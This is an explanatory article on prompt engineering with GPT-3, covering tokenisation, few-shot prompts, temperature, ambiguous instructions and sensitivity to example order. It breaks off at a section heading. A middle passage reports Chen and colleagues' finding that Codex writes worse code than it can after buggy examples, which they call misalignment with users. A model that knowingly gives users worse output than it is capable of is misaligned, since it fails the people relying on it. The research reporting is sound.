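# Prompt engineering with GPT-3: why good outputs needed hand-written prompts, and what that showed about latent capability

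## What was GPT-3, and what did it mean to prompt it?

GPT-3 (Generative Pre-trained Transformer 3) is a language model, a program that generates text. OpenAI presented it in a paper in May 2020 and opened it to selected outside users that June. OpenAI had trained it only to continue whatever text it received, so a user who wanted a translation, a summary or an answer had to write a prompt, a text whose likely continuation was what they wanted. Writing and revising prompts became known as prompt engineering. Early users found that GPT-3 could fail at a task under one wording and do it well under another. Some concluded that a model may have abilities that a given prompt does not bring out, which researchers call latent capabilities.

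### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 processes text as tokens. A token is often a common word with the space before it, and sometimes a fragment of a rarer word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. The scheme comes from GPT-2, OpenAI's smaller 2019 model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It was built with byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and merges sequences that often occur together, so frequent words get their own token and unusual strings break into several.

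The model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next in the training text.

To generate text, the software runs the same calculation repeatedly. If the text so far is "The kettle began to", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With invented numbers, "boil" might get 0.6, "whistle" 0.3 and "rust" 0.1 (a real model would also spread a small remainder over thousands of other tokens). The software picks one token at random, in proportion to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. If it picks "whistle", the model then computes new probabilities for what follows "The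 kettle began to whistle". This repeats until the output reaches a length limit or a marker for the end of the text. No separate component interprets what the user wants, so a request enters the calculation only as more text to continue.

### From fine-tuning to prompting

Prompting was a new way to use a language model. The usual practice had two stages, which *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) described for the first GPT. Developers trained a model on a large body of unlabelled text, then trained it again on labelled examples of the one task they cared about. The second stage, called fine-tuning, changes the model's parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, said that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples,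 and a new dataset for every new task. Rachel Lim, an engineer at OpenAI, told EnterpriseAI (2021) that many models before GPT-3 "had to be fine-tuned before they were useful at all".

GPT-2 had already shown another way. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* described getting results in question answering, translation and summarisation "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way". This worked because of the training text, which came from about 8 million web pages. Radford and colleagues found passages in these pages where a writer quotes a French phrase and then gives the English. To predict such passages well, a model has to produce a translation at the right point, even though nobody labelled them as translation exercises.

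Radford and colleagues' best-known prompt was "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which internet users write before a brief summary of a long post. They placed it after a news article, let GPT-2 generate 100 tokens, and kept the first three sentences as the summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary in words and phrases. The average score was 21.4 with the prompt and 15.0 without it. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, so the summaries were poor, and the paper describes GPT-2's performance on the task as rudimentary. Still, adding the prompt changed what the model did without any change to its parameters.

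To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 several pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. Its translations into French were slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from a bilingual dictionary. It did better from French into English, beating several earlier systems that were also trained without translated sentence pairs. This surprised the researchers, who had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data and had left only about 10 megabytes of French.

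### Training and release of GPT-3

GPT-3 kept most of GPT-2's design but was far larger, with 175 billion parameters compared to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Two collections of books supplied about 16%, and English Wikipedia about 3%.

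GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or very roughly 1,500 words of English. This limit, called the context window, covered both the prompt and the output.

OpenAI did not publish the model's parameters. It sold access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) called this a "text in, text out" interface in its launch post of 11 June. The company said it kept the model on its own machines because the API would bring in revenue, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and it could cut off customers who misused them. Access began as a private beta, which was free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). By 22 September, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it was licensing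 GPT-3 to Microsoft, the company had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

The launch post lists fine-tuning, or training on a customer's own examples, among the API's features, but users who got access in June 2020 found that they could not yet do this. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, a forum announcement from around mid-2021, opened self-service fine-tuning for three models in the GPT-3 family, Ada, Babbage and Curie. Customers who wanted to fine-tune Davinci, the full-size model, had to fill in a form and wait. Fine-tuning became generally available on 14 December 2021 with OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021).

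For about 18 months, the typical user of the full model could change very little except the prompt and a few settings. A user could edit a prompt and see the result in seconds, whereas fine-tuning required a dataset. Prompting did not necessarily get the best results the model could give. OpenAI, which was by then selling fine-tuning, reported that fine-tuning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems to between two and four times what prompts achieved.

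### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning it. They used three kinds of prompt, which differ in how many demonstrations, or solved examples, they contain. The same translation task can be written in all three forms.

A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstration:

```
Translate English to French.
window =
```

A one-shot prompt adds one:

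```
Translate English to French.
river = rivière
window =
```

A few-shot prompt adds several:

```
Translate English to French.
river = rivière
bread = pain
Thursday = jeudi
window =
```

In each case the wanted continuation is "fenêtre". Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in the context window, and did not always include an instruction. The model's parameters stay the same. The demonstrations affect the output only because they are part of the text the model continues, so they have to be sent again with every request.

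Zero-shot prompts are the most convenient to write but the hardest for the model to answer. Brown and colleagues called the setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not be able to tell from an instruction alone what format the answer should take. Their example was a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres, which does not specify the columns.

The format made a large difference on some tests and a small one on others. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of factual questions, which it had to answer without looking anything up, and on LAMBADA, where it had to supply the last word of a passage.

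| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

On WebQuestions, the same model scored nearly three times as high on the same questions with a few-shot prompt as with a zero-shot prompt. LAMBADA is the exception to the upward trend, since one demonstration produced a lower score than none, but the zero-shot prompt there also had a different layout from the one-shot and few-shot prompts, so the comparison isn't clean. Brown and colleagues also noted that more demonstrations were usually, but not always, better. Where a dataset allowed it, they tried several numbers of demonstrations on one set of questions and used the best number for the final test, so the published scores reflect some trial and error.

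### Settings and probabilities

Apart from the prompt, API users could control how the software chose tokens. The main setting was temperature. It rescales the model's probabilities before the random choice: the software raises each probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then divides by the total so that the results again add up to 1. Applied to the invented probabilities for "The kettle began to", this gives:

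| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boil | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| whistle | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| rust | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A low temperature favours the most likely token, and as the temperature approaches zero, the software picks that token every time. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Users generally set it low for questions with one right answer and high for fiction. The setting matters when judging a failure because, at a temperature of 1, the software in this example would pick something other than "boil" in 40% of attempts, even though the model ranks "boil" first.

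Best-of-n sampling generates n continuations independently and returns the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose n is 2 and the continuations are "whistle." and "boil.". If "whistle" has a probability of 0.3 and a full stop after it has a probability of 0.5, the first continuation has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the corresponding probabilities for "boil" are 0.6 and 0.4, the second has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the user receives "boil.". The continuation returned may or may not be correct, because the procedure selects only by probability.

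People also selected which outputs to share. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and succeeded about half the time on topics common in its training data. It also acknowledged choosing its published samples by hand. A striking output from that period may therefore be one of several attempts.

Users could also see each token's log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Logarithms are convenient because adding them replaces multiplying many small probabilities. For "boil." the natural logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92, which sum to −1.43. These figures showed whether a wrong answer was only slightly more probable than the right one, or whether the model had given the right one almost no probability.

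Brown and colleagues used such probabilities to score multiple-choice tests, rather than having GPT-3 write an answer. They computed the probability of each option as a continuation of the question, usually averaged per token so that long options were not at a disadvantage, and counted the most likely option as the model's choice. For three datasets, they instead divided the option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral cue such as "Answer:", to correct for options that are common phrases whatever the question. Even GPT-3's multiple-choice scores therefore depended on the researchers' decisions about wording and scoring.

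### Base models and chat models

Most readers will know language models through chat products such as ChatGPT. The models behind these products also generate one token at a time, but their developers have trained them further to follow instructions and reply as an assistant would. GPT-3 in its 2020 form was a base model, a model trained only to predict the next token.

When someone types a question, a chat model will normally answer it. A base model continues the question as if it were the opening of some unknown document. The most likely next line may be an answer, but if the text resembles an exam paper, it may be another question.

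### The names for the practice

OpenAI was using the verb "prompting" by February 2019. In its June 2020 API launch post, OpenAI wrote that customers could "program" the model by showing it a few examples, and put the word in quotation marks. Some early users extended the comparison to "prompt programming", in which a person writes a prompt, runs it, looks at what went wrong and edits it, much as with source code. OpenAI's own term in 2021 was "prompt design", which it treated as another name for few-shot learning. Users also spoke of "prompt engineering", the term that lasted. It is unclear who used it first.

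## Why did GPT-3 not simply do what it was asked?

GPT-3 often failed to carry out instructions because its training treated them like any other text. OpenAI had trained it to continue documents, and in many documents the text after an instruction doesn't carry it out. A worksheet may have "Translate into English" above ten French sentences, with blank lines beneath them. A forum post that asks for a summary of a novel may get jokes in reply, or an argument about the novel's quality.

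Early users traced most failures to four causes. The prompt could leave it unclear what the task was, or what sort of person was writing. The division of text into tokens could hide the letters or digits that a task depended on. Unsuitable sampling settings could produce a wrong answer even when the model ranked the right one first. Users found partial remedies by trial and error and shared them on blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gathered these methods and added their own in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They described the writer Gwern Branwen's demonstrations, which include fiction, poetry and parody, as the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's capabilities.

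### Instructions as text to continue

How likely a continuation is depends on what kind of document the prompt belongs to. If d stands for a kind of document, the rules of probability give:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(d | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, d)

The sum runs over every kind of document in which the prompt could occur.

Suppose a prompt consists of "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. In this example, with invented numbers, 50% of the documents containing this text continue with more French, 20% with a blank space for a student's answer, and 30% with an English translation. A model that has learned these proportions exactly will translate in 30% of its attempts at a temperature of 1. If the user rewords the prompt so that more French is no longer plausible, the blank space and the translation keep their ratio of 20 to 30, so the share of translations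 rises to 60%. If the user also rules out the blank space, the model will translate almost every time. These changes make a translation more likely but don't improve its quality.

The formula describes the text that OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict. The model only has to approximate the resulting probabilities and need not sort documents into kinds internally.

GPT-3's outputs fit this account. A request to summarise the plot of Harry Potter in the style of Ernest Hemingway could produce a string of profane reviews of twentieth-century literature. A heading for classic poems rewritten by an artificial intelligence produced the poems, followed by explanations of neural networks and comments attributed to well-known researchers. Both outputs are reasonable if the prompts come from web pages, the first about books and the second about AI.

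Brown and colleagues had the same problem when they tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. When they gave the model the first sentence of an article, it often continued as if the sentence were a tweet, adding replies and follow-up tweets. News made up a smaller share of GPT-3's training data than of GPT-2's, so GPT-3 was less likely to treat the sentence as the start of a news article. They solved the problem by putting three earlier news articles in the prompt, after which the model reliably wrote a short article when given a title and subtitle.

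Reynolds and McDonell recommended designing a prompt by asking what a human writer would put after it. They thought that treating GPT-3 itself as a person, by contrast, misled users. Users could test an unclear prompt by imagining that a stranger had emailed it to them with no explanation and asking what they would take it for. Prompts that describe a situation do better on this test. To get a simple summary, for example, users wrote "My second grader asked me what this passage means:" and pasted in the passage. A plain explanation naturally comes next in such a text.

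### Ruling out the wrong continuations

Reynolds and McDonell showed how to repair an unclear prompt with a translation example. With its French sentence shortened, the prompt was:

```
Translate French to English: Mon corps est un transformateur de soi.
```

The French means "My body is a transformer of the self." When this prompt failed, GPT-3 most often wrote another French sentence. Nothing in the prompt shows where the French text ends, and a French sentence is usually followed by another. Reynolds and McDonell described a series of changes to the prompt that each make an English continuation more likely.

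| Change to the prompt | Why it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line break after the French | A new line often separates a text from its translation | The French text may run over several lines |
| Write "Translate this French sentence to English" | The wording implies a single sentence | Nothing marks where the sentence ends |
| Put quotation marks around the French | The closing mark shows where the quoted text ends | The French may be a dialogue with several quotations |
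| Label the two languages | Text after the label "English:" should be in English | Very little |

The last version looks like this:

```
French: Mon corps est un transformateur de soi.
English:
```

This kind of format contains no instruction, yet Reynolds and McDonell considered it the most reliable. Their general rule was that a prompt should be consistent with the wanted continuation and inconsistent with unwanted ones. The rule helps explain why prompts with many demonstrations worked. After twenty pairs of French and English sentences, almost any plausible document continues with another pair, whereas after one or two pairs the text could more easily turn to something else.

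Reynolds and McDonell gave no success rates for the separate changes, so the order of reliability rests on their experience. They did test the labelled format on a standard set of sentences with two smaller models in the GPT-3 family, and it scored well above OpenAI's zero-shot wording. They found that under OpenAI's wording the model often did not attempt a translation. It wrote more French instead, or produced blanks and underscores, as if for a student to fill in. An average score does not distinguish a model that translates badly from one that translates well but only half the time. They recommended that researchers report benchmark scores both with and without the cases where the model made no attempt, wherever they can tell these from failed attempts.

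LAMBADA, the test in which GPT-3 had to supply the last word of a passage, has the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose a passage reads "Maria borrowed a ladder from Tom. On Sunday she gave it back to". The expected answer is "Tom", but "the" and "her" also fit, because the sentence could continue with "the neighbour" or "her friend". Nothing in the passage indicates that only one word remains, so a model that predicts ordinary text assigns some probability to words that could not end the sentence. Earlier researchers had partly addressed this by banning a list of common words as answers.

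Brown and colleagues turned the test into a fill-in-the-blank exercise instead, with solved examples in front:

```
Maria borrowed a ladder from Tom. On Sunday she gave it back to ____. → Tom
```

The blank followed by a full stop shows that one word completes the sentence. Several examples in this format raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier result by any model. At every model size tested, accuracy was lower with a single example than with none. The researchers suggested that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern. But the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, so a clearer prompt only helped if the model was good enough to use it.

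Some LAMBADA passages had appeared in GPT-3's training data, though Brown and colleagues' analysis suggested that this had a negligible effect on the scores.

### Who might have written the prompt

A prompt can make the task clear without showing who is writing. Reynolds and McDonell pointed out that GPT-3's probabilities cover how any person might continue a text, not how one particular person would. An answer to a medical question may come from a doctor, a worried patient or someone making a joke. If the prompt doesn't favour one of them, the model may answer as any of the three, and its answer may change the next time.

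One remedy was to name an author. For a moral question, Reynolds and McDonell suggested asking what Mahatma Gandhi, Ayn Rand or the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky would reply. Each name stands for a set of views and assumptions that would take paragraphs to spell out. Another remedy was to describe an author with the right skill. In their "master translator" prompt, they introduced a French phrase and then wrote that "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". This specifies both the task and the translator's skill, so a careless translation would contradict the prompt.

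A familiar situation could serve the same purpose. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to explain something thoroughly and simply, and to point out the user's mistakes. Reynolds and McDonell warned that listing these requirements might lead to a comic dialogue in which the other speaker says the user is always wrong and grows increasingly exasperated. They thought it more reliable to write the exchange as a conversation between a teacher and a student. Teachers in written dialogues usually explain things patiently and correct errors, so the user doesn't have to spell out those requirements.

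Fictional framing had its own risks, because GPT-3 continued the story whether or not the story contained an answer. Reynolds and McDonell wrote a template about a machine called the Expert Generator, which finds the person best qualified to answer a question. GPT-3 filled in the expert's name and then the reply. For a question about making advanced AI safe, it chose Elon Musk. When a user tried the template with a small algebra problem, it chose the mathematician John von Neumann. He then stared silently at the narrator each time he was asked the question, which was plausible in a short story but left the problem unsolved.

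Users also wrote the first lines of the answer themselves. This set the form, tone and author, because the model had to continue a text that already had them. The method helped with literary parodies, which GPT-3 would begin before drifting into one-line reviews of famous novels or fan fiction with a long preface. When users wrote the first two or three sentences of a sample parody, the model finished it and then wrote more like it. The drawback is that the user has to know roughly how a good answer starts, which is easy for a parody but harder for a question the user can't answer.

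In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), Arram Sabeti compared four prompts that differed only in their opening line. All four then gave the same invented title, "They Come From The Earth", and the same invented author, John Vickersonik. The first opening line introduced an award-winning short story, and the second just a short story. The third was written as if by the author: "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". The fourth began "Here is a short story from". Sabeti listed the prompts by the output quality he expected, from best to worst, and published five outputs for each.

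Sabeti found the order he had expected. One of the "award-winning" stories has a crowd watching a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". The first output under "plz enjoy" is presented as a true account of a 1999 incident that "happened to my family and I". In one story under the fourth opening, children find strange things in the ground and run home to tell their parents, who call scientists. Sabeti also found more spelling and grammar errors under that opening.

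The evidence is suggestive, but weak as a measurement. Sabeti judged the quality himself, knowing which prompt had produced which story, and five outputs at a fairly high temperature will vary a lot by chance. The groups also overlap in quality, since the fourth opening produced a competent science fiction passage about a colonel on a space station. Sabeti left out 4 of 24 attempts because they were not stories. They included a summary and a copyright notice, both of which can follow a title and an author's name on a web page.

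### Buggy code in the prompt

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested the effect more carefully on Codex, a model OpenAI made by training versions of GPT-3 further on public code from GitHub. The paper examined whether mistakes in a prompt would lead Codex to write worse code. It used HumanEval, a set of programming problems that each describe a function to write and include tests to check whether the code works.

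The researchers took 30 of the problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. They chose ordinary mistakes, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character, which often produce a wrong result without an error message. They then tested 158 problems with three kinds of prompt, at a temperature of 0.2. One kind showed three problems with correct solutions before the new problem, one showed three with buggy solutions, and one contained only the new problem. The problem under test never appeared among its own examples.

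Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. It also wrote significantly worse code with no examples than with correct ones. The researchers then tried adding a comment before the new problem that told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. This helped a little, but the code was still worse than after correct examples.

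*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the result as unwanted imitation. After buggy examples, larger Codex models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones, but their performance fell more relative to clean prompts. In the training data, buggy code is likely to precede more buggy code, so a model that predicts the data better also reproduces this pattern better. Training rewards the most likely code, even when the user wants the best code the model can write.

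Chen and colleagues also considered whether the buggy examples were so unlike the training data that they disrupted the model, leaving it unable to write good code after them. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs. The gap also grew with model size, which is further evidence against this explanation, since one would expect larger models to cope better with unusual input.

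Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned with its users. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell apart the situations in which the user wants each. A model counts as capable of something if prompt engineering, or fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, can bring it out. The correct examples had shown that Codex could write better code. For the second condition, they assumed that they could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction to write correct code. This is the weakest step in the argument, because they did not report doing so.

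Later work on other code models found much larger drops in a harder test. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters had to complete a function from its first part. On problems adapted from HumanEval, the models solved 41.1% to 54.9% when the first part was sound, and 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. With no first part at all, they solved 3.9% to 9.3%, which was more than they solved with a flawed one.

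These figures are only partly evidence of imitation. Chen and colleagues' buggy examples were separate, finished functions, which the model could ignore. In the 2023 test, the bug was inside the function that the model had to complete, so the model had to work around it to answer correctly. The models often completed the function just as they did when the code was sound, which suggests that they were not responding to the bug at all, rather than imitating a careless programmer.

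Users of GPT-3 learned without such tests to proofread their prompts, because a prompt full of typos made a careless continuation more likely.

### Letters and digits hidden inside tokens

Better wording could not fix every failure. Some tasks depend on the letters in a word or the digits in a number, but GPT-3 received text as a sequence of token numbers. In the vocabulary it shared with GPT-2, the word "nine" is token 30,888, and "70710" can be a single token, 42,877. The string "10" can be token 940, or token 16 for "1" followed by token 15 for "0". A token's number carries no information about the letters or digits in it, so a model can learn these only indirectly, for example from texts that spell words out.

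This explanation fits GPT-3's trouble with rhyme. The model could define and discuss rhyme and lay out a poem in the right form, but its lines often didn't rhyme. Two words that sound alike may have no tokens in common, so the model would have to learn the connection separately for a great many pairs. Users tried putting spaces between letters and adding pronunciations in the International Phonetic Alphabet, but neither produced reliable rhymes outside common pairs that the model had probably memorised.

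Changing the format did help with other letter tasks. Users reported that GPT-3 solved anagrams much better if they put spaces between the letters, which gives each letter its own token. Acrostics, poems in which the first letters of the lines spell a word, also worked better when the prompt set out the relevant letters separately.

Brown and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could recover words that had been altered in one of five ways. They gave it up to 100 examples in the prompt.

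| Alteration | Words recovered, % |
|---|---|
| A random space or punctuation mark between letters | 67 |
| Letters shifted round in a cycle | 38 |
| Letters scrambled, except the first two and last two | 40 |
| Letters scrambled, except the first and last | 15 |
| Word spelled backwards | under 1 |

GPT-3 did best on the task in which inserted characters break the word into single letters or very short pieces. This would be expected if tokenisation was the obstacle, but the task is also the only one that leaves the letters in order, which could also explain the result. Brown and colleagues noted that an average GPT-3 token covers about 0.7 of a word, and that to succeed the model had to work out what its tokens were made of.

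Arithmetic gave clearer results. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without a mistake and got about 80% of three-digit sums right. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and about 10% on five-digit sums. Users found that writing longer numbers with commas raised accuracy several-fold. One of them, Matt Brockman, checked this on thousands of sums of different sizes and found that adding dollar signs helped further.

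Tokenisation may explain why commas help. Without them, the tokeniser may split one five-digit number into two digits and three, split another into four and one, and leave a third whole. The digits of two numbers in a sum then rarely line up, and the model has to learn a separate rule for each combination. A comma forces a break after the thousands, so "70,710" becomes "70", a comma and "710". No group has more than three digits, and groups with the same place value line up. Commas may also help because people often use them when writing out sums with large numbers, so the training data may contain more correct arithmetic in that form. The improvement alone does not show how much each reason contributed.

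Neither explanation involves a change to the model's parameters, so a user who tested GPT-3 only on numbers without commas would have underestimated its arithmetic. But no prompt that users tried got GPT-3 to rhyme. The model may never have learned how most words sound.

### Sampling settings and token probabilities

Even with a clear prompt and convenient tokens, random sampling could produce a wrong answer, and the risk grew with the length of the answer. Suppose an answer is five tokens long, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a single wrong token 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the whole answer is right in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of attempts. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right token rises to 0.988, and the whole answer is right in 94% of attempts. This success rate approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

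If the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, lowering the temperature does not help, and the user has to change the prompt. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6, the user gets the right answer in 40% of attempts at a temperature of 1, in 31% at 0.5 and never as the temperature approaches zero. In the translation example, more French was the most likely continuation, so at a temperature near zero the model would have continued in French every time.

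For fiction, users chose a high temperature because the most probable text tends to be dull or repetitive. Best-of-n sampling, which returns the most probable of several outputs, seemed to help with difficult factual questions but was risky for poetry because it tended to return repeated phrases and famous poems the model had memorised. One user who wanted new variations on Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" kept getting pieces of the original back.

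The log-probabilities that the API reported helped users tell these cases apart. An unexpectedly improbable stretch of the prompt might point to a typing error or a strange layout. If a sensible output turned to nonsense just after a token with a very low probability, the random choice of that token was probably the cause, and a lower temperature might fix the problem.

Comparing the probability GPT-3 gave the right answer with the probabilities it gave other answers was often the most informative check. A right answer that came a close second suggested that a small change to the prompt might be enough. In one test, a user gave GPT-3 examples of parity, a task in which the answer is 0 or 1 depending on whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. However many examples the user added, the model gave 0 and 1 almost exactly equal probabilities, so changing the temperature could not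 recover the right answer. The examples had taught the model the format, but there was no sign that they had helped with the task itself. Some problems of this sort need several steps of working, and users had more success when the prompt asked the model to write those steps out.

### Which causes remain in 2025 and 2026

Developers still train base models to predict the next token, so an instruction is still text to continue. Base models now vary widely in how often they answer a plain question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), researchers tested six base models with and without a template around the question. One template, which presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant, made Meta's Llama models and the DeepSeek models more likely to answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models worked best without a template and answered every question that way.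 DeepSeek-V3-Base, the largest model tested at 685 billion parameters, answered least often without a template, and the researchers called it nearly a pure base model.

Some recent base models answer more readily than GPT-3 did, possibly because their training data contain more replies written by AI assistants, which were rare on the web when OpenAI trained GPT-3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data, but some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A model trained on such pages has seen many questions followed by helpful replies. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3-Base was the model that answered least often without a template.

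Researchers therefore still write prompts for base models much as GPT-3's users did. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gave base models a one-line instruction to answer the question, then the question after the label "Q:", then the label "A:" with nothing after it. The labels serve the same purpose as "French:" and "English:" in the translation prompt. The researchers kept the prompt short so that its wording would not itself trigger the reasoning they were studying.

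Uncertainty about who is writing comes from the same training, so it should affect any base model, although the Codex measurements are from 2021 and cover only code. Temperature works as it did in 2020, so an unsuitable setting can still cause errors.

Tokenisation also still causes errors in models trained to follow instructions. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested one such model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by changing how the software divided its input, without changing the model. Splitting words into single characters improved its performance on tasks that depend on spelling, such as listing words whose first letters form a given acronym. Its performance on sums with ten-digit numbers improved when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as commas had grouped them for GPT-3.

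The direction of grouping matters because numbers differ in length. Take the sum 1,234,567 + 89,012:

| Grouping | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| In threes from the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 890 · 12 |
| In threes from the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 89 · 012 |

When a number's digits are grouped in threes from the right, the last group always holds the hundreds, tens and units, but when they are grouped from the left, what it holds depends on the number's length.

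According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 still receives numbers in groups of three digits from the left, with one or two digits left over at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. When there were digits left over, GPT-5 made more misalignment errors, in which a model adds digits from the wrong columns. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 showed a similar pattern. Models that appear to receive each digit as a separate token did not, but they tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may therefore help with arithmetic, and the researchers suggested that mixing tokens of different lengths partly cancels the benefit.

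## How much did small changes to a prompt matter, and why?

Reordering the solved examples in a prompt could move the score of a smaller version of GPT-3 from near chance to over 90%. Reordering doesn't make the task clearer, so ambiguity cannot explain the change. In 2021, researchers traced much of it to biases that made GPT-3 give some answers too often, and corrected part of the error by adjusting the probabilities it assigned to answers. Most measurements show smaller effects in models from 2024 and 2025, and some of the remaining variation comes from how researchers score the answers.

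### Order, examples and format

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, changed one part of a few-shot prompt at a time and measured the result. In one test, SST-2, a model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and guessing would get about half right. The researchers drew ten random sets of four solved examples and gave each set to a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

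Reversing the order of two examples in the prompt reduced the share of test sentences the model labelled correctly from 88.5% to 51.3%. The higher score came when a negative review of a Disney sequel was placed before a positive review of an independent film.

The researchers wrote 14 more formats for the task, including questions and answers, conversations, text that looked like web pages, and versions with other words for the two labels. Some formats did better on average, but accuracy in all of them varied widely with the choice of examples.

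Adding examples or using a larger model did not reliably solve the problem. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over five random sets of examples, followed by the standard deviation (±), which measures how far the scores typically lay from the average. In DBPedia, the model sorts short descriptions into categories such as "company" or "artist". In TREC, it identifies what kind of answer a question calls for, and in CB, it decides whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

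| Test | Parameters | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.7 billion | 57.2 | 67.3 ± 7.9 | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 54.0 ± 4.3 |
| SST-2 | 175 billion | 71.6 | 93.3 ± 2.8 | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 95.6 ± 1.0 |
| DBPedia | 2.7 billion | 36.0 | 25.9 ± 4.4 | 61.0 ± 12.8 | 72.6 ± 4.5 |
| DBPedia | 175 billion | 22.0 | 79.3 ± 3.0 | 84.6 ± 5.8 | 82.3 ± 7.8 |
| TREC | 175 billion | 47.4 | 57.7 ± 6.0 | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 45.6 ± 4.0 |
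| CB | 175 billion | 30.4 | 50.9 ± 6.7 | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 59.6 ± 11.3 |

The full-size model's accuracy was fairly steady on film reviews, but on CB with four examples its standard deviation was more than 19 points. Adding examples sometimes lowered average accuracy. The full-size model lost about 15 points on TREC going from four examples to eight, and the smaller model lost 10 points on DBPedia going from no examples to one.

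In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether an order of prompt examples that worked well for one model would also work well for another. They gave four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of GPT-3 the same four examples in all 24 possible orders. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. They also ranked the orders by accuracy for each model. The rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

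They found no general rule for arranging the labels either. Four examples with two of each label allow six patterns, such as two positives followed by two negatives, and the patterns that worked well differed from model to model, so a user could not have found a good order on a cheap model and relied on it with an expensive one.

The order of examples affected the full-size GPT-3 much less on some tasks. On SST-2, its accuracy averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. These figures rest on only two sets of examples in 12 orders each, because the API was expensive. They still suggest that the jump from 54.3% to 93.4%, measured on a much smaller model, exaggerates what users of the full-size GPT-3 would have seen when classifying film reviews.

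### Three biases towards particular answers

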